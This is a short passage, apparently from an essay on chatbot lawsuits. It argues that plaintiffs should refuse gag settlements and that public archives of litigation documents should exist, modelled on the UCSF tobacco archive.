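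Nora can help by refusing a settlement that forbids her to discuss the behaviour. Chapman and colleagues also recommend public archives of documents from these lawsuits, with exceptions for privacy, trade secrets and legal privilege. The tobacco settlements led to such an archive at the University of California, San Francisco, and researchers have used it in hundreds of publications. An archive for chatbots could include the audit and the company's internal warnings but leave out users' conversations. It would also help people the deployer cannot email, such as a user's sister who has never had an account and wonders why the user has stopped calling.
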